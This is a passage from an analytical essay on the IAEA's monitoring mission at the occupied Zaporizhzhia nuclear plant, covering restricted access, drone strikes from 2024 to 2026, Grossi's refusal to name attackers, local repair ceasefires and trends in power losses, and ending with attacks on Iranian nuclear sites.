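| Gate that holds water in the cooling pond | Open in August 2023, closed in December | Ukraine still listed it as closed in April 2024 |
| Maintenance plan for 2024 | Managers showed an outline in January | No copy for detailed review |
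| Control room staff | No questions about qualifications in January 2024 | Team could only count them |
| Five reported drone strikes | Closed in April 2024 on security grounds | No inspection in the days after the strikes |

The turbine halls mattered most for the second principle, which bars heavy weapons. On 1 September 2023 the IAEA reported military trucks in the hall of Unit 1. Trucks are not on Grossi's list of heavy weapons, but a hall that can hold a truck can also hold a rocket launcher. The agency wanted to see all six halls, but its *Update 187* (2023) reported that the team could confirm the status of only one at a time. The Russians could therefore move a vehicle from a hall the monitors were about to inspect to one the monitors had already checked. From mid-October 2023 the north-western part of every hall was off limits, according to Ukrinform's *Russians prevent IAEA experts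 from accessing reactor rooftops at Zaporizhzhia NPP*.

The closure of the reactor halls in December was more serious, because these halls contain the reactor core and the spent fuel. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *IAEA experts not been granted access to reactor hall of ZNPP*, Grossi said it was the first time the team had failed to get into the hall of a reactor in cold shutdown. When a new team asked again for Unit 6 on 12 January, the managers replied that the hall was "sealed". They insisted that this was not a refusal and offered a visit in about a week, according to the IAEA's *Update 205* (2024). They let the team in the following week. The delay may have had an ordinary technical reason, but earlier teams had visited such halls without hearing of any seal, and a week gave the managers enough time to change what the team would see.

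Outside investigators could fill some of these gaps. In September 2023 Greenpeace published work it had commissioned from McKenzie Intelligence Services, a British firm that used satellite images and other open sources to locate Russian rocket launches between 1 and 18 kilometres from the plant. The monitors often heard outgoing artillery "from near the plant", but they could not go and look for the guns. The first principle bans attacks from the plant itself, so firing from a field two kilometres away doesn't clearly break it, however much the nearby reactors shelter the gunners.

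### The drones of April 2024

On 7 April 2024 drones struck the plant, the first direct attack on it since November 2022. This time the monitors saw the damage the same day. The plant's managers told them about the strikes, and the monitors went to three places, including the top of Unit 6, whose roof they had still been asking to see in October 2023.

The IAEA's *Update 220* (2024) reports that the experts found drone remains at all three sites. The top of Unit 6's dome was lightly scorched, and a concrete slab that supports water tanks was scored. The drone at the reactor building seemed to have been aimed at surveillance and communication equipment there. The experts also saw blood next to a damaged military logistics vehicle outside a laboratory. While they were on the roof, Russian troops opened fire on what looked like another approaching drone, and an explosion followed near the reactor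 building. Whoever was flying it either did not know the experts were there or was not deterred by their presence.

Grossi's first public account got an important detail wrong, the number of direct hits. In a post that day, which Newswav reprinted, he wrote of "at least 3 direct hits" on the main reactor containment structures. The Arms Control Association's *Drones Hit Zaporizhzhia Reactor Building* says he reported a direct hit on the dome of Unit 6 at an emergency meeting of the IAEA's Board on 11 April. He later told the Security Council that the other two drones had landed close to the main reactor. The mistake was understandable on a chaotic day, but if he had also named an attacker then, he might have had to withdraw that too.

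The managers reported five more incidents between 5 and 9 April: one near the plant's oxygen and nitrogen facility, one at the nearby port, one above a turbine hall, and two at the training centre just outside the perimeter. The monitors heard rifle fire and a loud explosion at 11:05 on 9 April, the time the plant gave for a drone explosion on the training centre's roof. They asked to see all five places but could not get into any of them for security reasons, according to the IAEA's *Update 221* (2024). In all, they inspected the sites of three of the eight reported strikes.

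Those refusals are odd if Russia's account was true, because Russia wanted the world to know about the strikes. The danger may have been real, since drones were still arriving, but on the Sunday the same managers had let the team stand on a reactor while a drone was in the air.

By the end of the month at least a week had passed without reports of new drone attacks on the site, according to the IAEA's *Update 225* (2024). The publicity may have contributed to the pause, but so may many other things neither army discussed publicly.

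### The fire and the drone by the ponds, August 2024

On the evening of 11 August 2024, one of the plant's two large cooling towers caught fire. The monitors had heard explosions all evening and saw thick dark smoke. World Nuclear News' *Fire at Zaporizhzhia cooling tower* (2024) reports that one explosion came just as the managers told them that a drone had apparently hit the tower. The reactors were shut down, so the fire did not affect nuclear safety.

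The plant's management blamed the fire on a Ukrainian kamikaze drone, TASS reported. Zelensky said the Russians had started it and that Ukraine expected a response from the IAEA, according to RBC-Ukraine. Energoatom, as quoted by Espreso, suggested negligence or arson by Russian troops. In Komersant's *IAEA fails to find out cause of fire at Zaporizhzhya NPP*, Yevhen Yevtushenko, the head of the Ukrainian district across the water, suggested that the Russians had burned a large number of car tyres in the tower.

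The team got in the next day. It found the damage concentrated inside the tower at the level of the water nozzles, about ten metres up, and the ash and debris at the base largely undisturbed. It saw no tyres or drone parts and could not reach a definite conclusion, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA experts continue Zaporizhzhia cooling tower fire investigation* (2024).

The team returned on 13 August to see the nozzle level. The monitors stayed on the ground for safety reasons while plant staff filmed and photographed the interior for them, as the IAEA's *Update 244* (2024) describes. The pictures showed scorch marks and fire debris but no foreign objects, according to Report's *IAEA fails to name cause of fire at ZNPP cooling tower*. Grossi concluded that the fire had probably not started at the base. The IAEA's *Update 248* (2024) reported that he inspected the tower himself in early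 September, but the agency still did not announce a cause.

This evidence counts against Yevtushenko's tyre explanation, unless someone carried the tyres ten metres up and they burned away completely. It fits a drone better, since a drone could easily hit the tower at that height, but one would expect to find at least a motor or a piece of the warhead. Moreover, people who worked for one of the accused parties filmed the best evidence. They may have filmed everything faithfully, but the monitors had no way to know what was outside the frame.

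In the second incident, on 17 August, a drone carrying explosives blew up on the road around the plant's perimeter. The explosion was close to the ponds that cool the reactors' essential equipment, and about 100 metres from Dniprovska, then the plant's only working 750 kV line. The monitors went there at once and reported damage to the road that appeared to be caused by an armed drone, with no casualties and no damage to equipment. The plant's management blamed Ukraine, but the IAEA again did not name an attacker.

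Russia gave the monitors quick access on 7 April, 12 August and 17 August, when it wanted to blame Ukraine for the damage. It delayed or did not give access to places where Ukraine had accused it of hiding something, such as the roofs and turbine halls. The five refusals of April 2024 do not fit this pattern, so expected benefit does not fully explain Russia's decisions. But a monitor who needs the host's permission to enter a room will, on average, see more of what the host wants known.

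### The Security Council meeting of 15 April 2024

The argument about naming attackers peaked eight days after the strike on Unit 6, when the Security Council met at the request of the United States and Slovenia. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that Russia had been about to request a meeting too.

Grossi told the Council that the attacks were a flagrant violation of the principles and had to stop, but he did not suggest who was responsible. Nebenzia responded by agreeing with the day's assessment "regardless of who provided" it and referring to Grossi as "that person". He explained that he was showing how strange it sounded when Grossi used phrases such as "whoever might be behind the attacks". He called on the agency to end its "verbal balancing act" and say where the attacks came from. (That wording is from the verbatim record; the United Nations' *Prospect of Nuclear Accident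 ‘Dangerously Close’ at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant in Ukraine* has "linguistic tightrope".) He said the agency's hesitation only encouraged Kyiv.

Ukraine's ambassador, Sergiy Kyslytsya, called the strikes "a well-planned, false-flag operation" by Russia, meant to distract from the occupation. He asked why anyone would use small drones designed for infantry and vehicle targets to attack reactors built to withstand the heaviest strikes. Nebenzia asked why Russia would endanger the only one of Ukraine's five nuclear plants that it controlled.

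Both questions rest on doubtful assumptions. Kyslytsya assumed that the attacker wanted to break open a reactor, but the monitors thought the drone had been aimed at surveillance equipment, which a small drone is well suited to destroying. Nebenzia assumed that a staged attack would have put Russia's own plant at risk, but a drone that leaves a scorch mark on thick concrete carries little risk and would have been an easy way to embarrass Ukraine.

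Nebenzia also made factual claims that the IAEA's reports contradict or complicate:

- He said the agency's experts were "witnessing everything first-hand". They had not been able to enter the training centre, which was on his own list of Ukrainian targets.
- He said Grossi had not uttered a word about access. According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council, Grossi had said that his teams "need timely access", and at least eight members asked for the same.
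- He said a drone had hit the canteen while food was being unloaded from a truck, injuring three people. The monitors described a military logistics vehicle outside a laboratory. If this was the same strike, both descriptions could be true, since armies also transport food, but Nebenzia left out the word "military".
- He placed the drone shot down on 8 April on the turbine hall of Unit 5. The managers had told the IAEA it was Unit 6.

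A visit to the turbine hall would have quickly resolved the last of these. Sierra Leone's representative asked for a thorough and impartial investigation with all parties cooperating, much as Gabon's had in 2022, but the Council again did not order one.

Grossi spoke last, telling members that the eighteenth team of monitors would travel to the plant the next day and that he had just finished arranging their safe passage with both governments.

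### Grossi's defence

Grossi explained his policy most fully in 2026, when strikes had become more frequent and Russia was pressing him harder. In July RIA Novosti asked when the agency would be ready to condemn a side publicly. He replied that he understood why people in Moscow, "and not only in Moscow", wanted him to take the microphone and declare country A guilty and country B innocent. But he said the agency would have to check all the circumstances independently to do so. Since it could not, he tried to say as clearly as possible that such attacks were unacceptable.

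In October he put more weight on impartiality, calling it fundamental for an international organisation, and said he would concentrate on the agency's technical mission. He told RIA Novosti that Western governments, too, sometimes asked him to name culprits. He also said the agency had no mandate to engage in politics.

At a press conference in Vienna on 18 November, he returned to the subject of verification. TASS quoted him as saying "We are not political analysts" and reported that he described the agency as an international corps of observers who must be able to check what they say. According to the Russian state news site Vesti, he acknowledged both political and technical reasons for the policy. He added that the agency had a duty to inform the world promptly about attacks, even those it could not verify.

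When the monitors cannot inspect a strike, the only account they can pass on usually comes from the plant's Russian managers. The IAEA attributes this account to the plant, with phrases like "the ZNPP said", but a hurried reader may well mistake an allegation in an IAEA statement for an IAEA finding. Kyslytsya complained to the Council that Russia was using the agency's presence for propaganda.

### What the critics want

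Russia wants Grossi to name Ukraine as the attacker. Mikhail Ulyanov, its envoy in Vienna, told RIA Novosti in September 2026 that Grossi had not done so because he wanted to avoid spoiling relations with Kyiv and the West. Nebenzia had warned in 2024 that the agency's efforts would lose much of their meaning if it kept describing attacks without naming the attacker.

Ukrainian critics make the opposite complaint, that neutral language treats the occupier and the occupied alike. Greenpeace supported part of this complaint in a 2023 analysis of the mission, arguing that the agency had too few inspectors and faced too many restrictions to do its job, did not admit this openly, and played down Russian breaches of the principles.

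They all worry about deniability. If the monitor never identifies anyone, an attacker can strike, blame the other side, and expect the official report not to rule that story out. Under the deterrence condition set out earlier, such a monitor raises the chance of blame only a little.

The episodes partly support this criticism, since nobody has faced identifiable consequences for the drones of April or August 2024. But the monitors did not let both sides deny everything. They reduced the disagreement about what had happened, though not about who had done it. After 7 April 2024 Ukraine said that Russia had carried out the attack, not that there had been none. Russia could not deny the mines, and Ukraine could not keep insisting that there were explosives on the roofs.

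### Could he have named anyone?

Grossi's argument about verification is strong for the drone strikes. A shell leaves a crater whose shape indicates where it came from, which is how the OSCE's monitors traced the rockets that hit Mariupol in 2015. But a pilot can steer a drone around a building and hit it from any side. Both armies build small drones from similar commercial parts, so wreckage alone may not identify the sender. The drones' range would not identify the sender either, because the Ukrainian-held bank was only several kilometres away. An investigator would also want recordings of the drone's radio signals, serial numbers from its components, and data from nearby air defences. Nuclear safety experts do not normally carry equipment for recording radio signals, and the Russian army controlled the air-defence data.

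On 7 April the monitors watched Russian soldiers on a roof shoot at an incoming drone, and they thought the strike on Unit 6 had been aimed at Russian surveillance equipment. This fits a Ukrainian attack on military equipment better than a Russian deception, which would have required the soldiers to pretend or to be unaware of the plan. I would not name an attacker on that evidence, and Grossi was right not to.

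The verification argument does not explain Grossi's language about things the monitors saw directly. They saw the mines, and the managers said the military had put them there. They saw army trucks in a turbine hall, and the managers turned them away from reactor halls and roofs. Grossi could have named Russia as responsible for all of this without any investigation.

Grossi's argument about impartiality fits these cases better. Because Russia holds the site, nearly everything the monitors can prove concerns Russian conduct. They cannot see the launch of the drones that Russia blames on Ukraine. If Grossi named a party whenever he had proof, he would publish a growing list of Russian breaches and no Ukrainian ones, even if Ukraine had sent every drone. The list would be accurate but misleading. Still, he could have named Russia and explained the imbalance each time, and his silence misleads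 in Russia's favor.

The argument about Grossi's mandate is the weakest. He wrote the May 2023 reporting clause himself, and it did not bar him from promising to identify violators when the evidence allowed.

Defenders of the policy also argue on practical grounds that the mission would lose its access if it named a culprit. Either government can block a rotation, and the United States told the Council in April 2024 that Russia was already using the drone strikes as a reason to scale back the monitors' access. An IAEA finding against Ukraine might have been just as damaging, since the teams travelled through Ukrainian territory.

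Nobody can test this directly, because Grossi never named an attacker. His restraint may have kept the monitors at the plant, but the Russians still closed the turbine halls to them in October 2023 and the reactor halls in December, and these were the rooms they most needed to see. The OSCE's mission survived for seven years after its finding on Mariupol, although armed men kept obstructing its patrols.

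The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has tried to avoid the choice between access and attribution by giving attribution to a separate team. Its inspectors used to report only whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria. In June 2018 its member states voted, over Russian objections, to let it identify the perpetrators too. The new team's first report, in April 2020, held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in 2017. Syria refused to let the team in, so it worked from samples, images, interviews and expert analysis. The IAEA's Board, where Russia has no veto, could set up a similar team without involving the monitors at Zaporizhzhia, though Russia might well retaliate against them anyway.

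## December 2024 to December 2026: harder access, local ceasefires and more frequent strikes

At 2:05 p.m. on 10 December 2024, a drone hit an IAEA armoured vehicle while the agency was changing its team at the plant. The explosion destroyed the rear of the vehicle, but the driver and the security officer inside escaped unhurt, according to the IAEA's *Update 264* (2024). The Arms Control Association's *Drone Strikes IAEA Vehicle at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant* (2025) reports that they were on Ukrainian-held territory, about eight kilometres from the front line.

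Grossi told the IAEA's Board two days later that the vehicle was clearly marked and that the drone hit none of the three Ukrainian vehicles also in the convoy. "Whoever did this knew exactly what was being done," he said. He called the strike a direct attack meant to harm or intimidate the agency, SpaceWar reported, but again did not say who was responsible. Zelensky called it a deliberate Russian attack, according to Arab News' *Drone hits IAEA vehicle on road to Russian-held Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2024), while Moscow blamed Kyiv.

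If Grossi was right about the intent, the fear of harming foreigners did not deter the attacker. No government retaliated, but nobody had been hurt, so there was little to retaliate for. Russia had a possible motive. Since 2022 it had wanted the monitors to travel through territory it controlled, and an attack on the road across the front made that more likely. This motive does not prove that Russia was responsible, and Grossi inferred the intent from which vehicle the drone hit.

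The 26th team reached the plant the same day and started work at once. The IAEA's *Update 265* (2024) said the agency would stay.

### A longer and harder posting

A month before the attack, the 25th team had crossed the front line in the usual way. Afterward the agency wanted firmer safety guarantees from both armies, and getting them took months. It called off a rotation in February 2025 because of fighting near the route. The replacements arrived on 1 March, for the first time through Russian-held territory. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry condemned the journey as a violation of Ukrainian sovereignty and accused Russia of forcing the route on the agency. The IAEA told its Board that the next rotation was also late and ended on 23 May.

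On 20 November 2026 Vesti reported that four experts of the 37th team had taken over. The plant's managers said Russian soldiers, national guardsmen and police had protected the rotation. The escort alone does not show which route the experts took, since Russian troops had also escorted teams that crossed the front.

The monitors' average posting roughly doubled in length after the drone attack. Based on the team numbers, the agency changed its team 25 times in the 831 days from September 2022 to the attack, or about once every 33 days. In the 710 days from the attack to November 2026, it changed the team 11 times, or about once every 65 days.

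A route through Russian-held territory also removes Ukraine's veto over rotations. Ukraine can protest or make the road dangerous, but only Russia decides whether to open it. The IAEA then depends even more on Russia, the government whose conduct its monitors are best placed to observe.

Inside the plant, access to the reactor halls improved. By the spring of 2025 the monitors were routinely visiting all six, including those the managers had closed in December 2023. But they still could not enter the western parts of the turbine halls, where they continued to report a military presence. They also had no access to the gate of the cooling pond, the 330 kV electrical yard of the thermal power station or the plant's central warehouse. The IAEA told its Board in June 2025 that it had found no indications of a breach of the five principles in the previous three months, but that these restrictions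 kept it from fully assessing compliance.

Where they had access, the monitors could still settle a dispute quickly. In March 2025, news reports described a fuel leak at the plant, but the managers denied it. The monitors went to the three diesel tanks on 28 March and found them intact, with no smell of fuel and no sign of recent repairs.

### How a local ceasefire works

In the autumn of 2025, Grossi began arranging local ceasefires, a different kind of work for the agency. Power lines had to be repaired before the war ended, and electricians would not climb pylons under fire. The seventh ceasefire, in September 2026, shows the steps involved.

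On 20 August 2026 military activity north of the Dnipro cut Ferosplavna-1, the plant's last working power line. The diesel generators started, but no new fuel was arriving. *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026), by the Dutch nuclear regulator ANVS, dates the last delivery to March. Stocks fell to little more than a week's supply, and staff ran the cooling pumps only intermittently.

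The agency usually proposes a time window to both governments, which then have to agree on it and give orders to their troops. It also sends observers to the repair site. They are separate from the team living at the plant, which is across the river from much of the damage.

The truce took effect on Saturday 5 September. Deminers cleared the ground, and Ukrainian technicians repaired the line over three days while IAEA staff watched (World Nuclear News, *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*, 2026; *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days*, 2026). Grid power returned on Monday. The plant drew 11 MW that evening, and its operators put the generators back on standby.

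These truces succeeded where the protection zone had failed, probably because they require little of either side. No troops have to leave, and the two sides don't have to agree on whose land the plant stands on. Russia gets electricity for a plant it holds, and Ukraine reduces the risk of an accident on its own territory. The observers also only have to watch the one place where a breach would matter, for the few days when it could occur, which is much easier than watching a whole plant for years.

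| Ceasefire | In effect | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2025 | Dniprovska, lost 23 September | Power back on 23 October |
| 2 and 3 | Between late October 2025 and mid-January 2026 | Lines serving the plant | Further repairs |
| 4 | January 2026 | Ferosplavna-1, lost 2 January | Working again by early February |
| 5 | From 27 February 2026 | Ferosplavna-1, lost 10 February | Restored 5 March |
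| 6 | From 5 June 2026 | Dniprovska, lost 24 March | Line repaired, but a damaged substation kept it out of use |
| 7 | From 5 September 2026 | Ferosplavna-1, lost 20 August | Restored 7 September |
| 8 | Autumn 2026 | Lines serving the plant | Ferosplavna-1 working until 25 November, Dniprovska still out |
| 9 | 5 December 2026 | Ferosplavna-1, lost 25 November | Restored the same day |

The first truce ended a power outage of exactly a month, according to NEI Magazine's *Power restored to ZNPP*. The IAEA's *Update 341* reported that four truces had allowed five repairs by February 2026.

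The two sides have sometimes agreed on a truce fairly quickly. The fifth truce started 17 days after the line failed, the seventh after 16 days and the ninth after ten, but the sixth took 73 days. The IAEA's *Update 346* (2026) explains that the damaged cables hung over the Dnipro, which is the front line there, so the crews would have to work between the two armies.

A truce around one repair site does not protect the rest of the network. On 11 June 2026, six days into the sixth ceasefire, an attack on a substation across the river cut the plant's last connection to external power while crews were preparing to repair the other line, according to Arab News' *Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant loses all external power despite ceasefire for repairs* (2026). The attack may not have broken the truce, since the substation may have been outside the agreed area.

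Farrey (2026), in *UK statement on Ukraine to IAEA Board of Governors*, praised the truces as necessary but objected that Russia's aggression had forced the IAEA to negotiate them, and said the simplest way to reduce the risk was for Russia to withdraw. That is true, but the statement offered Grossi no measures he could use in the meantime.

Fuel also became a subject of negotiation. On 1 December 2026 the plant told the agency that it had received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly its first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). Grossi wants "properly monitored" deliveries, and in August Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, suggested that the IAEA could accompany a fuel convoy. Monitors would presumably have to reassure Ukraine that the diesel was going to the plant's generators and not to army vehicles,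 which also use it.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

For most of 2025 the attacks landed near the plant rather than on it. In July the monitors visited two places in Enerhodar where officials said shells and drones had struck. They saw debris and broken windows but could not immediately confirm the cause. The IAEA's *Update 305* (2025) added that the training centre just outside the site had also come under attack. In August the monitors saw smoke rising from an auxiliary facility 1,200 metres from the perimeter. The managers said shells and drones had hit it.

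One morning that month, the team also heard just over an hour of outgoing artillery from very near the perimeter while inspecting the dry storage site for spent fuel, according to the IAEA's *Update 308* (2025). Russia held that ground, so the guns were almost certainly Russian. They were apparently just outside the fence, where the first principle does not clearly apply.

In 2026 the strikes began to kill plant employees. On 27 April a drone attack killed a driver at the plant's transport workshop, in an industrial area a few kilometres from the site. The plant's management blamed Ukraine. Grossi urged all parties to show restraint and reminded them of the pillar that protects operating staff, according to the IAEA's *Update 348* (2026).

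News coverage could obscure this neutral language. Interfax's *Attacks on Zaporozhye NPP unacceptable, IAEA opens probe* (2026) reports in its first paragraph that the IAEA promised to investigate "a Ukrainian drone strike". In the statement the article quotes, the agency promised only to "look into the incident". Someone who read only the first paragraph would have thought that the agency accepted Russia's account.

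On 3 May the management reported a drone strike on the laboratory that monitors radiation outside the plant. The team visited the next day and found damaged weather instruments that no longer worked, according to Arab News' *IAEA says drone damaged equipment at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine* (2026). In an accident, forecasters need wind data to predict where a radioactive release would travel.

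A more serious strike came on 30 May, when a drone hit the turbine hall of Unit 6. Rosatom blamed Ukraine and said no key equipment was damaged. Euromaidan Press' *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine's nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the monitors asked for access and later found a hole in the wall and damage to the metal cladding of an empty pipe several metres away. Grossi said it was the first time since April 2024 that military activity had directly affected the site, but he did not name an attacker.

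The worst incident for the staff was in August, when a drone exploded at a bus stop that plant workers used. The managers told the monitors that it had killed one person and injured 19 others, three of them seriously. Grossi called endangering personnel a clear violation of the seven pillars. Attacks on local infrastructure had also disabled more than two-thirds of the radiation monitoring stations outside the plant by mid-July, through damage or loss of power, according to *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026). Staff raised the water level in all six spent-fuel pools so that the fuel would stay covered for longer if cooling failed.

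### Who should run the plant

While the strikes continued, negotiators discussed who should run the plant after the war. An American draft peace plan of November 2025 would have restarted it under IAEA supervision and divided its electricity equally between Russia and Ukraine. In December Zelensky described a later American proposal for a joint enterprise of the United States, Ukraine and Russia, with an American as chief manager. He preferred a venture between Ukraine and the United States alone. Russia wanted Rosatom to stay in charge. Rostampour reported that, as of September 2026, Ukraine still opposed both the American and the Russian proposals.

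Each plan would change the monitors' position. IAEA supervision of a working plant would need far more than four people. American managers would be a stronger tripwire than the monitors are, because a single powerful government would have its own citizens and money at the site. Striking the reactors would then bring Russia or Ukraine into a quarrel with Washington. Both governments could foresee that, which may be one reason why Zelensky wanted the Americans to come in and the Russians to leave.

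### Did the monitors reduce attacks?

The IAEA counts the times the plant has lost every external power line. The total was 7 when Grossi announced the five principles on 30 May 2023, 12 in March 2026, and 28 by 26 November 2026. The table divides the war into four periods. A "hit" means a strike on the site itself, so it excludes strikes on the training centre, the workshop, the laboratory and the bus stop. The last two columns use the number of months with at least one hit because nobody has a reliable count of individual shells.

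| Period | Months | Complete losses of power | Losses per month | Months with a hit | Share of months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February 2022 to May 2023 | 15 | 7 | 0.47 | At least 4 | 27% |
| June 2023 to June 2025 | 25 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 4% |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 9 | 4 | 0.44 | 0 | 0% |
| April to November 2026 | 8 | 16 | 2.00 | 1 | 13% |

The months with hits are March, August, September and November 2022, April 2024 and May 2026. August 2024 would be another if a drone caused the cooling tower fire, but the IAEA never established whether one did.

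The long lull in power losses was not just luck. At the rate of the first period, we would expect nearly 12 losses in the following 25 months, and if losses were independent, the chance of one or none would be well under one in a thousand. Losses come in clusters, so the true chance is higher, though probably still small. Something changed in the middle of 2023, and again in 2025 and 2026.

The monitors' presence was steady, so it cannot by itself explain why the rate fell by more than nine-tenths and then rose fiftyfold. The monitors arrived in September 2022, before most of the first seven losses, and stayed through the lull and the surge that followed. There were about as many of them in November 2026 as in October 2022.

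The five principles fit the dates a little better, since the lull in power losses started almost as soon as Grossi announced them. But attacks on the site had already died down six months earlier, after the bombardment of November 2022. The principles were also still in force, with the same reporting clause, when the power losses returned, so any restraint they placed on the two armies in 2023 did not last.

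#### Fewer lines, more failures

Part of the surge comes from the plant having one working line instead of two. With two, it loses all external power only when both fail at once. If each line were out 5% of the time and they failed independently, the plant would be without external power for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. With only one line, it would be without external power 5% of the time, or 20 times as much, even if attacks on the lines did not increase. All 16 losses in 2026 came after 24 March, when Dniprovska failed and left the plant with only Ferosplavna-1.

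Dependence on a single line cannot be the whole explanation. The plant also depended on one line, Dniprovska, from 7 May 2025, when damage disconnected Ferosplavna-1, until Dniprovska failed on 23 September. It lost all power twice in those four and a half months, or 0.44 times a month, compared with twice a month in 2026. The remaining line in 2026 was the weaker one, and it depended on substations north of the river that were under attack. Energoatom's *Zaporizhzhia NPP experienced another blackout* (2026) says the IAEA attributed the 2 June loss to a drone strike on the Nikopolska substation.

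The count also gives equal weight to an interruption of an hour and one of a month. Between 23 September 2025 and 5 December 2026, three long outages kept the plant on diesel for about 58 of 438 days, or 13%. They occurred in the autumn of 2025, in August and September 2026, and in November and December 2026. By time spent on diesel, the situation had already become much worse in 2025, before the number of losses rose sharply.

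#### The grid, the drones and the front

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's electricity system is another likely cause. On 13 December 2025, widespread military activity disrupted the national grid and disconnected both of the plant's lines for more than two hours, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*. The IAEA also reported that during one grid failure in early 2026, a reactor at a Ukrainian-controlled plant shut down automatically, others had to reduce power, and Chornobyl lost all its external supply for about an hour. Those who struck the grid on such days probably did not consider the monitors at Zaporizhzhia.

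Ukraine's Energy Ministry attributes the plant's blackouts to Russian military action in general, as it did after the twentieth blackout, on 20 June 2026. The IAEA often could not establish a cause. Komersant Ukrainian's *Zaporizhzhia NPP Has Lost External Power Supply Again* reports that the agency had none for the power loss of 1 August. Some of the losses may have been faults in a damaged network, which weakens any count of "attacks" based on them.

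Weapons and the location of the heaviest fighting also changed, and neither change required either government to alter its opinion of the monitors. In 2022 both armies relied mainly on artillery, while by 2026 cheap drones could hit a workshop, a bus stop or a transformer many kilometres away. IAEA teams recorded more than 100 drones near Ukraine's nuclear sites in about two weeks around the end of May 2026. The heaviest ground fighting in 2024 was further east, in the Donetsk region, which may have spared the plant's power lines for a time.

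#### No plant without monitors

The monitors' effect is hard to measure because there is no similar occupied plant without monitors to compare with Zaporizhzhia. The six months before the monitors arrived in September 2022 are a poor substitute, because they include the original assault and some reactors were still generating power. Ukraine's four other nuclear sites cannot serve as an unmonitored group, because the IAEA has kept staff at them since early 2023.

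They do at least show that monitors are not enough to prevent an attack. An IAEA team was at Chornobyl on 14 February 2025, when a drone badly damaged the steel arch over the reactor that exploded in 1986. In 2026 another drone struck the spent-fuel storage facility there, a few hundred metres from the fuel containers. The first strike released no radiation, and Britain reported no immediate radiological consequences from the second.

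IAEA experts visited several substations in late 2024 and returned to three in early 2025. There had been no further air attacks on the ones they had visited. This would be expected if attackers avoided places that international experts had just photographed, but a few substations over a few winter months provide very little evidence, and the experts were there only briefly. Attackers were hitting substations again by June 2026.

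The location of the strikes is the best evidence for some restraint. Power losses multiplied and drones killed plant workers nearby, but only one strike in 2026 reached the site where the monitors live and work. The witness effect and the tripwire effect would both produce this pattern, since both are much weaker at a substation across the river.

But the pattern would probably be much the same without the monitors. Russia has little reason to damage a plant it holds, and Ukraine wants the plant back in working order. Both would suffer from a release of radiation. A substation, by contrast, is a useful target in a war against the grid, and a workshop full of army or company vehicles is easy to hit. The monitors may have added to these reasons for restraint, but the record doesn't show how much.

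#### What the IAEA claims for itself

Grossi said in August 2025 that the agency's sustained presence had been "essential to our ongoing efforts to reduce the risk of a nuclear accident", according to the IAEA's *Update 310* (2025). A mission can lower that risk by helping to restore power after an attack it could not prevent. Grossi did not claim that the monitors deter attacks, so the sharp rise in power losses since then does not refute his statement.

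By that standard, the agency has a good case. It had arranged nine truces by December 2026, and at least three of them ended outages that had lasted ten days or more. In September 2026 the plant was running out of diesel and approaching a blackout. Without the agency, the two governments might have found another intermediary or made a deal directly, since the plant's managers were still in contact with Ukraine's grid operator about the power supply. But they had done neither in the weeks before each truce, when both had good reason to.

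The local ceasefires for repairs may not have required monitors to live at the plant. Grossi's office conducted the talks, and separate teams observed the repairs. The resident monitors mainly provided information. They could check the generators and fuel tanks themselves, so Ukraine did not have to rely entirely on Russian managers to learn how urgent a repair was. That probably made agreement easier, although visiting inspectors could have done some of the same work if Russia had let them in each time.

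## June 2025 to 2026: inspectors and foreign staff at nuclear sites attacked in Iran and the Gulf

There is no similar plant without monitors to compare with Zaporizhzhia, but attacks on other nuclear sites since June 2025 are a rough substitute. Israel and the United States bombed sites in Iran where IAEA inspectors had recently worked. Hundreds of Russians worked at Iran's Bushehr power plant while strikes landed nearby. In May 2026 a drone cut the external power to a reactor at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where the IAEA had no resident team.

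### Inspectors in Iran during the twelve-day war

Iran's enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that splits most easily. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far short of the roughly 90% used in bombs. IAEA inspectors were in Iran to verify such material under the country's safeguards agreement. They last checked this stock a few days before Israel began air strikes on 13 June, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025).

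The inspectors had another visit planned for the day the strikes began. Iran had just declared a new underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency was due to make its first visit there on 13 June, according to Iran International. Grossi later said that his inspectors were already in Isfahan and had to cancel when the nuclear complex there came under attack, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Israel either did not know about the visit or did not consider it a reason to wait.

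There is no public evidence that the attackers warned the agency or planned around its staff. In *Rafael Grossi*, an interview for the American broadcaster PBS, Walker (2026) recalled Grossi saying the 2025 strikes had "blindsided" him. Grossi said of the attacks that began in February 2026 that he was "not informed in advance of military operations". Israel's first strikes in 2025 came before dawn, when inspectors would not have been at work, but air forces have other reasons to attack at night.

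The inspectors spent the war in Tehran, in somewhat reduced numbers, and the agency followed the damage through satellite images and reports from Iran's nuclear regulator. According to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025), in the first week Israel destroyed an above-ground enrichment plant and the site's electricity supply at Natanz, damaged four buildings at Isfahan, and struck centrifuge workshops in Karaj and Tehran. The United States then struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The strikes spread some radioactive and chemical contamination inside the buildings, but the agency received no reports of higher radiation off-site.

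Neither attacker hid what it was doing, so the inspectors had nothing to add as witnesses. They also had almost no tripwire effect, because they were not living at the targets. The war therefore provides little evidence about whether people living inside Natanz would have deterred an attack. It does show that having inspectors in the country, with a right to visit the targets, was not enough to deter one.

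Grossi would probably not have left people inside Natanz if he had expected an attack. When an Israeli strike seemed possible in April 2024, Iran closed its facilities for a day and Grossi kept his inspectors away longer, until the situation was "completely calm", according to Iran International's *IAEA Inspectors Kept Out of Iran’s Facilities for Fear of Israeli Attack*. He was right to protect them, but like the governments that withdrew their citizens from the OSCE mission in February 2022, he removed people when their presence might have deterred an attack.

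### How Iran turned on the agency

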